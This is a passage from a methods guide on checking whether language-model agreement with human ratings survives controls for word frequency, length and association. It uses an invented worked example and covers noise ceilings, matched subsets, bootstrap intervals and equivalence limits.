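| Boost from context, using the word list | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Boost from context, using the model | 16.7 | 22.9 |

The context seems to favour the two words equally with frequencies from the word list, but it favours "coriander" much more strongly with the model's own frequencies. Subtracting frequency could therefore give either result, depending on where the frequencies come from.

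Researchers can estimate a model's own word frequencies by having it generate text and counting the words, but this works badly for rare words. Even with ten million samples, Hopton and colleagues obtained estimates for fewer than half of the Finnish words they needed. They also tried adding up the probability the model gave a word at every point in the generated text, whether or not the word appeared there. These estimates varied less than a tenth as much from sample to sample. But their model, mGPT, is multilingual and generated disproportionate amounts of Hebrew, Greek and Russian, so its estimates for English words may be less trustworthy than those from a model trained mainly on English.

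Hopton and colleagues propose three principles for choosing a frequency measure. The measure should accurately estimate frequency in the text it comes from, reflect what people expect, and come from the same model as the probabilities in context. A study of human-model agreement may need two measures to satisfy all three, and a regression can include both.

If the model's own word frequencies aren't available, the next best option is to repeat the analysis with several frequency lists. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) did this for Spanish reading times. After controlling for frequency and length, surprisal still predicted how long people looked at a word, even when the model was given only the three preceding words. The result was the same with frequency counts from Spanish subtitles. This is reassuring, although two lists can share the same errors.

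### Conditions that do not overlap

Regression will produce an adjusted difference even if the two conditions have no words of similar frequency. Suppose the possible endings in a test have Zipf values from 4 to 6, with an average of 5, and the impossible ones have values from 1 to 3, with an average of 2. The average log probability of the possible endings is 6 higher. If each Zipf step raises log probability by 1, frequency accounts for 3 of the 6, and the other 3 seems to be an effect of whether the ending is possible. If each step raises it by 2, frequency accounts for all 6.

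The researcher can estimate the slope within each condition, but no words lie between 3 and 4 to show whether the same slope applies there. The software gives no warning of this and calculates the margin of error as if the assumed shape were correct. Plotting the word properties for each condition reveals the problem. The researcher can then limit the analysis to the range where the conditions overlap, or find new words that fill the gap.

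### Adjusting a matched test

Matching discards words, but it doesn't depend on the shape of a property's effect, so errors in the slope do less harm when the words are already matched. In the matched thunder pairs, the living words were more common by 0.13 on the Zipf scale. The adjustment is 0.13 if each Zipf point adds 1 to log probability and 0.26 if it adds 2, a difference of 0.13. The same uncertainty about the slope changed the result by 3 in the unmatched example.

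A researcher writing a new test can therefore match loosely, to keep more words and ensure that the conditions overlap, and then adjust for the remaining differences. With very few items, close matching is safer, because 20 pairs can't support a regression with several predictors and a nonlinear term. For an existing test, adjustment may be the only option. Adjustment is also more useful for measuring agreement across items that differ in association, since matching could remove most of that variation.

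Matching words on a noisy frequency measure and then adjusting for the same measure doesn't correct the measure's errors. If two words have identical subtitle counts, adjusting for those counts changes nothing, even if one word is much more common in the model's training text. It is better to match on one measure, such as subtitle counts, and adjust for another in the regression, such as training-text counts. The adjustment can then remove some of the difference that matching missed, if the two measures don't have the same errors.

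## How to check that human-model agreement survives

If a model agrees with people only because both follow word frequency, length and association, their agreement should disappear once those properties favour neither answer. But agreement can also drop because the controlled test has fewer or less varied items, and it can appear to hold because the test is too small to detect a loss. The six steps below are meant to tell these cases apart.

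The worked example uses an invented set of 200 minimal pairs, with 20 for each of ten concepts. One concept is that only living things can be frightened. Ten people rate how much sense each sentence makes on a scale from 1 to 7. The human gap for a pair is the sensible sentence's average rating minus the odd one's, and the model's gap is the same difference in log probability. Across the 200 pairs, the human gaps have a standard deviation of 1.50.

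### Step 1: Estimate the reliability ceiling

Ten other people would give somewhat different averages, so even a perfect model couldn't match these averages exactly. Suppose the variance of people's gaps, 2.25, consists of 1.82 from real differences between items and 0.43 from the chance of who took part. As *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives, the highest correlation a model can expect is the square root of the real share:

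√(1.82 / 2.25) = 0.90

In practice, the researcher can't observe the real share and has to estimate it from how well people agree with one another:

1. Split the ten people into two groups of five.
2. Average each item's gap within each group, and correlate the two sets of averages across the 200 items.
3. Do this for all 126 possible splits and average the correlations. With more people, 1,000 random splits are enough.
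4. Correct for the size of the groups with the Spearman-Brown formula, reliability = 2r / (1 + r).
5. Take the square root.

In the example, the halves correlate at 0.68 on average, so the reliability is 1.36 / 1.68 = 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. Step 4 is necessary because an average over five people has twice the noise variance of an average over ten. Step 5 is necessary because both halves are noisy, whereas a perfect model has no noise.

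Researchers often forget to take the square root of the reliability when they calculate the highest possible correlation. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* reports that most studies it surveyed use the reliability itself, which is the highest share of variance a model could explain. This makes the ceiling too low, so the model seems closer to it than it is. In the example, a model that correlates with people at 0.60 reaches 67% of the correct ceiling but 74% of the mistaken one. Ceilings can also be too low for other reasons. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the common ways of estimating ceilings for brain recordings all give values that are too low in some settings. One of them does so when the people recorded differ consistently from one another.

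A model can also agree with half of the participants better than the other half does without having passed the ceiling. In the example, a perfect model would correlate with five people's averages at √0.68 = 0.82, while the other five people's averages correlate with them at only 0.68. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model's predictions about ideological differences correlated at 0.47 with half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated with each other at 0.35.

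A model can correlate with the average human rating more strongly than people correlate with each other and still have room to improve. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, compared models with eight people who had rated how related 67 objects are, two at a time. The ratings of any two people correlated at between 0.36 and 0.65, with a median of 0.50. GPT-5-mini correlated with the average of all eight at 0.78, higher than the correlation between any two people. But if two people typically correlate at 0.50, the average of eight has a reliability of about 0.89 and a ceiling of about 0.94, well above the model's 0.78.

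Using more raters makes the human judgments more reliable, which raises the ceiling on measured human-model agreement. *SCRIBE* (2026) estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item for its out-of-context judgments and 25 to 29 for its in-context judgments. Concept tests usually put words in sentences, so ten raters may be too few.

If the model's ratings vary from run to run, that also lowers the ceiling. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the human and model reliabilities before taking the square root. If the model's answers had a reliability of 0.90, the ceiling in the example would fall from 0.90 to 0.85. Averaging several runs of the model raises the ceiling again.

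### Step 2: Measure raw agreement

The model's gaps correlate with people's at 0.60 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.68), which is 67% of the ceiling. It makes sense to report both the correlation and the percentage because the ceiling is an estimate.

If people rate several properties, each needs its own ceiling. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, to rate 695 words that children learn early. They compared the results with published human ratings of 21 properties. For concreteness, every model's ratings correlated with human ratings above 0.82. For arousal, the intensity of the emotion a word provokes, every correlation was below 0.45. People may also agree less with one another about arousal, so these results don't necessarily mean that the models grasp concreteness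 much better.

There is some evidence that human ratings of arousal are noisy. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, left arousal out of an experiment on object names because the spread of different people's ratings of the same object was 3.53 times the spread between objects. For size, the ratio was 0.41. With 20 raters per word, these ratios imply that a model's correlation with the average human rating could reach at most roughly 0.78 for arousal and over 0.99 for size. If the arousal ceiling also applied to the words used by Hagihara and Miyazawa, a correlation of 0.45 would be 57% of the maximum. Noise in the human ratings would then explain part, but not all, of the gap between arousal and concreteness.

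The ceiling also applies to a particular set of ratings, not to the property in general. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, found a correlation of 0.66 between GPT-4's and people's ratings of arousal, using different words and raters. GPT-4's lowest correlation in that study was 0.39, for dominance, the degree to which a word makes people feel in control. Trott had no figure for rater agreement on dominance, so it is unclear whether the model or the ratings caused the low correlation.

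### Step 3: See how well word properties predict people

Next, the researcher predicts people's gaps from the differences in frequency, length and association alone. To avoid fitting noise, they divide the items into ten groups, fit a regression to nine and predict the tenth, repeating this until every item has a prediction. In the example, the predictions correlate with people's gaps at 0.45.

A regression finds the weighted sum of the three properties that best fits people's responses, so we wouldn't expect a model that used only such a sum to exceed about 0.45. The model in the example reaches 0.60, so it must be using something else. That could be knowledge of the concepts, but it could also be a nonlinear effect of frequency or a kind of association that the measure misses.

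Word vectors can be a surprisingly strong baseline. In the study by Ogg and colleagues, GloVe, an older set of word vectors, correlated with people at 0.64, ahead of GPT-3.5 (0.46) and Mistral-7B (0.53). GPT-5-mini's 0.78 is less impressive next to that figure. But people in that study rated how related the objects were, which is close to what association measures. Word vectors should do worse on a test of what can discover a cure.

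Huynh's experiment, adapted from a board game, shows what can go wrong without a reference point. The model knows a hidden pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and has to help a listener find it among 100 possible pairs by choosing one of six descriptions of size. "About the size of a football" fits this pair best. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well, but it would help the listener more because it fits fewer of the other pairs.

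Huynh tested six models from the Qwen3 family and one from the OLMo family, none larger than about 8 billion parameters. Each model scored the descriptions in three ways: by summed log probability, by average log probability per token, and by log probability corrected for the description's general probability. In all 21 combinations of model and scoring rule, the model's choices depended reliably on which item it saw, more than a fixed preference for some descriptions would explain. Many researchers would take this as a sign that the models were doing the task.

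The measure of interest was how much the chosen description would help the listener, from 0 for the least helpful option to 1 for the most helpful. Because the game is small, Huynh could calculate exactly what several strategies would score:

| Chooser | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.46 |
| The 21 combinations of model and scoring rule | 0.46 to 0.67 |
| Similarity of word vectors, no language model | 0.64 |
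| Always the best-fitting description | 0.69 |
| Always the most helpful description | 1.00 |

Eight of the 21 models were indistinguishable from random choice, although they responded to the items as reliably as some of the others. Across all 21, response reliability correlated at only 0.30 with distance from random choice. The word vectors outperformed 15 of the models. The models were evidently responding to something in the items, but Huynh could not identify it.

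The result comes from small models and 125 items about size, and the three other dimensions Huynh tried did not show the same reliable response. The intervals are about ±0.06, so the eight may also be slightly better than chance. Huynh had not yet collected any human data, so the study doesn't measure human-model agreement. It is still a good argument for using reference points that don't come from the model. For agreement, these are the reliability ceiling, the word-property baseline and the agreement that remains after shuffling the model's scores among the items, which should be close to zero.

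### Step 4: Measure agreement on a matched subset

The researcher now keeps only the items whose two endings are close in frequency, length and association with the context, using tolerances fixed before seeing any scores. In the example, 80 of the 200 items qualify, and agreement on them is 0.47. Partial correlation on all 200 items gives about the same figure if the model's gaps correlate at 0.55 with the word-property predictions. Getting similar figures from both methods is mildly reassuring, because they can fail for different reasons.

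Agreement has dropped by 0.13, but this may be because the matched items are a different mix, not because word properties were controlled. Ogg and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini correlated with people at 0.86 on pairs of objects from the same category, such as a cow and a goat, but at 0.63 on pairs from different categories, such as a cow and a phone. A control that happened to remove same-category pairs would therefore lower agreement a good deal, even if word properties played no part.

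### Step 5: Compare with random subsets of the same size

To measure the effect of test size alone, a program draws 80 of the 200 items at random, calculates agreement and repeats this 1,000 times. If the matched items are spread unevenly over the ten concepts, each random subset should have the same number of items per concept as the matched subset. Having fewer items doesn't lower agreement on average, but it makes any single result less certain. In the example, the random subsets average 0.60, and the middle 95% of them run from 0.48 to 0.70. The matched subset, at 0.47, is just below that range, so its size is unlikely to explain its lower agreement.

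People's gaps also vary less on the matched items (standard deviation 1.34) than on all the items (1.50), which could by itself weaken the correlation. To allow for this, the program sorts all the items into five bands by the size of people's gaps, then randomly draws as many from each band as the matched subset has there. These random subsets have about the same spread as the matched one.

| Items | Number | Spread of people's gaps | Ceiling | Agreement |
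|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Random subsets | 80 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 (0.48 to 0.70) |
| Random subsets with equal spread | 80 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.56 (0.43 to 0.67) |
| Matched subset | 80 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The narrower spread accounts for about 0.04 of the drop, leaving 0.09 unexplained. The ceiling is also lower for the subset, because the real differences shrink while the noise in the ratings stays the same. The researcher therefore has to estimate the ceiling again for the subset.

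The control itself may cause some of the narrowing in people's ratings. If association influences how people rate the items, removing differences in association will make their ratings more alike. Comparing only with subsets of equal spread could therefore hide part of the loss in agreement, so it is safer to report both figures, 0.13 and 0.09.

The model's scores need the same check. Hagihara and Miyazawa found that people rate "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", while the models gave all such words low ratings. The models' taste ratings for these words did not vary, so there was no correlation to calculate.

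### Step 6: Put an interval on the change

The last calculation is a bootstrap of the change in agreement:

1. Draw 200 items with replacement from the original 200, keeping each item's label as matched or unmatched.
2. Calculate agreement on the matched items in this draw.
3. Calculate the average agreement in random subsets of the same draw with equal size and spread.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first.
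5. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Both figures have to come from the same bootstrap draw because they share items. An unusual item that raises one will often raise the other, and separate bootstraps would lose this correlation. In the example, the change is −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05.

This interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of raters. The program can account for both by also drawing the ten raters with replacement each time, although ten are too few to reliably estimate how much people vary.

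### Why the usual tests mislead

Neither significant agreement on the matched items nor the lack of a significant drop shows that agreement survived. In the example, agreement on the matched items is still significant, with p below 0.001, and the drop is not significant, because the interval for the change includes zero.

If agreement is still significant after adding the controls, that means only that it is probably above zero. With 80 items, any correlation above 0.22 is significant, so agreement could have fallen from 0.60 to 0.23 and still be significant. The threshold falls as the number of items grows, and with 1,000 items a correlation of 0.07 would be enough.

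"No significant drop" has the opposite fault, because it is easier to meet with a small test. If only 20 items had survived matching, the margin of error on the change would have been about ±0.3, and agreement could have halved without the drop being significant. A researcher who wanted the model to pass could set the matching tolerances so strictly that few items survived.

A researcher can check that agreement survives by testing whether the loss in agreement is smaller than an amount that would matter. The researcher chooses this limit before seeing the results, then compares it with the interval estimate of the loss. Agreement has survived if the whole interval is below the limit, and has failed to survive if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive.

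Suppose the researcher decided in advance that losing more than a quarter of the raw agreement of 0.60, or 0.15, would count as failure. The interval runs from a loss of 0.23 to a gain of 0.05, so the result is inconclusive. If the true loss is 0.09, ruling out a loss of 0.15 would require reducing the margin of error from 0.14 to below 0.06. That would take about 440 matched items, or 1,100 items in all if two fifths remain after matching. It is better to do this calculation before collecting the ratings.

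No formula gives the right limit, but a researcher can base it on how the model will be used or on a known difference in agreement between models. For example, someone who wants to replace human raters in a pilot study might need agreement of at least 0.50, whatever it was before. If a much weaker model's agreement with people is 0.15 lower than this model's, a loss of that size would eliminate this model's advantage.

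Whatever the limit, the researcher can test it on two artificial models. The first, a weighted sum of the word properties plus noise, should fail, and the second, a separate group of people's ratings plus noise, should pass. If the procedure can't distinguish the two with the planned number of items, the researcher won't learn much from using it on a real model.

Huynh followed the same principle for a different question, fixing 0.05 as the smallest effect of interest before running any model. Huynh also could not distinguish eight results from random choice, and calls this "a precision statement rather than an equality claim". That description would also fit many reports that agreement did not fall.

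### Four outcomes and what to do next

**Agreement holds** if the whole interval for the loss in agreement is below the limit. The measured word properties then explain little of the agreement, but other properties might. The next experiment is a crossed test, which includes items where association favours the wrong ending. If people and the model still agree on those items, a missed form of association is a much less likely explanation, because it would have to favour the opposite ending from the measured association.

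**Agreement shrinks** if the whole interval is beyond the limit but agreement on the matched items is still clearly above zero. In that case, some of the original agreement came from the word properties. Whether this was a confound depends on which property was responsible, so the next experiment matches on one property at a time, with new items if necessary. A loss after matching on frequency and length points to a confound, but one that appears only after matching on association may be over-control. An experiment like the one with the invented word "blick" could test for over-control.

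**Agreement vanishes** if its interval on the matched items lies entirely below some small value, also fixed in advance. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because with 80 items an observed correlation of 0.05 would still be compatible with a true one of 0.27. The ceiling for the subset needs checking first, since low agreement among participants limits how well any model can agree with them. It also helps to check whether the model still picks the sensible ending. If it and the participants get nearly every item right by similar margins, there may be no differences left to correlate.

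If neither of these explains the result, the next experiment is to write new matched items on which people's ratings vary widely, and to score the model both by log probability and by asking it directly. If the model's scores don't agree with people's ratings under either method, the sceptical explanation of the original result is probably right. People and the model might still share a habit of association whose effect the matching removed.

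**Agreement holds for categories but not for items** when the model and people have difficulty with the same kinds of item, but not with the same individual items within each kind. The invented items below show how the overall correlation can still be high in this case.

| Item | People's gap | Model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened, first item | 5 | 8 |
| Frightened, second item | 4 | 9 |
| Buttered, first item | 2 | 3 |
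| Buttered, second item | 1 | 4 |

The correlation across all four items is 0.87, yet within each category the model puts the items in the opposite order from people. To detect this in a larger set, the researcher subtracts each category's average from the gaps and correlates what remains. If half of the real variance in the worked example lies between the ten concepts, the ceiling for differences within concepts falls from 0.90 to about 0.83. The correlation between category averages is also uncertain when there are few categories. With ten, a correlation of 0.90 has a confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98.

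Studdiford and Lupyan's results showed some of this pattern, with close agreement between category averages and weaker agreement within categories. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a more extreme case. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the replies into four types. Overall, the models mentioned things people can sense, such as a painting for "art", about as often as people did, but for different nouns. The researchers then correlated how often models and people gave each type of reply for each noun. The best model's correlation averaged only 0.38 across the four types. The human data had a reliability of 0.97, so noise in those data can't explain the low correlation.

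The same models did much better when asked to rate nouns on named properties, such as how strongly a word relates to colour or emotion. On the 93 nouns common to both tasks, they reached 78% of the ceiling in the rating task and 32% in the listing task. Chlapanis and colleagues use the reliability as the ceiling rather than its square root, so both percentages are somewhat too high, but the difference between them is far too large for this to matter. A model may therefore have information about individual items that shows up in one task but not in another.

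Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, report a milder version of this for idioms, sarcasm and slang. The models they tested generally matched people's average ratings of a type of sentence better than they matched people's sense of which individual sentences were alike.

The next experiment after this outcome would stay within one category and vary only the critical word. For example, "The thunder frightened the ..." could end with "horse", "oyster", "ghost", "robot" or "statue". People's ratings of these sentences should differ for reasons related to the concept, and 25 or more raters per sentence would measure the differences well. If the model's scores follow people's ratings across these words, with frequency, length and association matched as closely as the words allow, the model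 is tracking more than the type of question.
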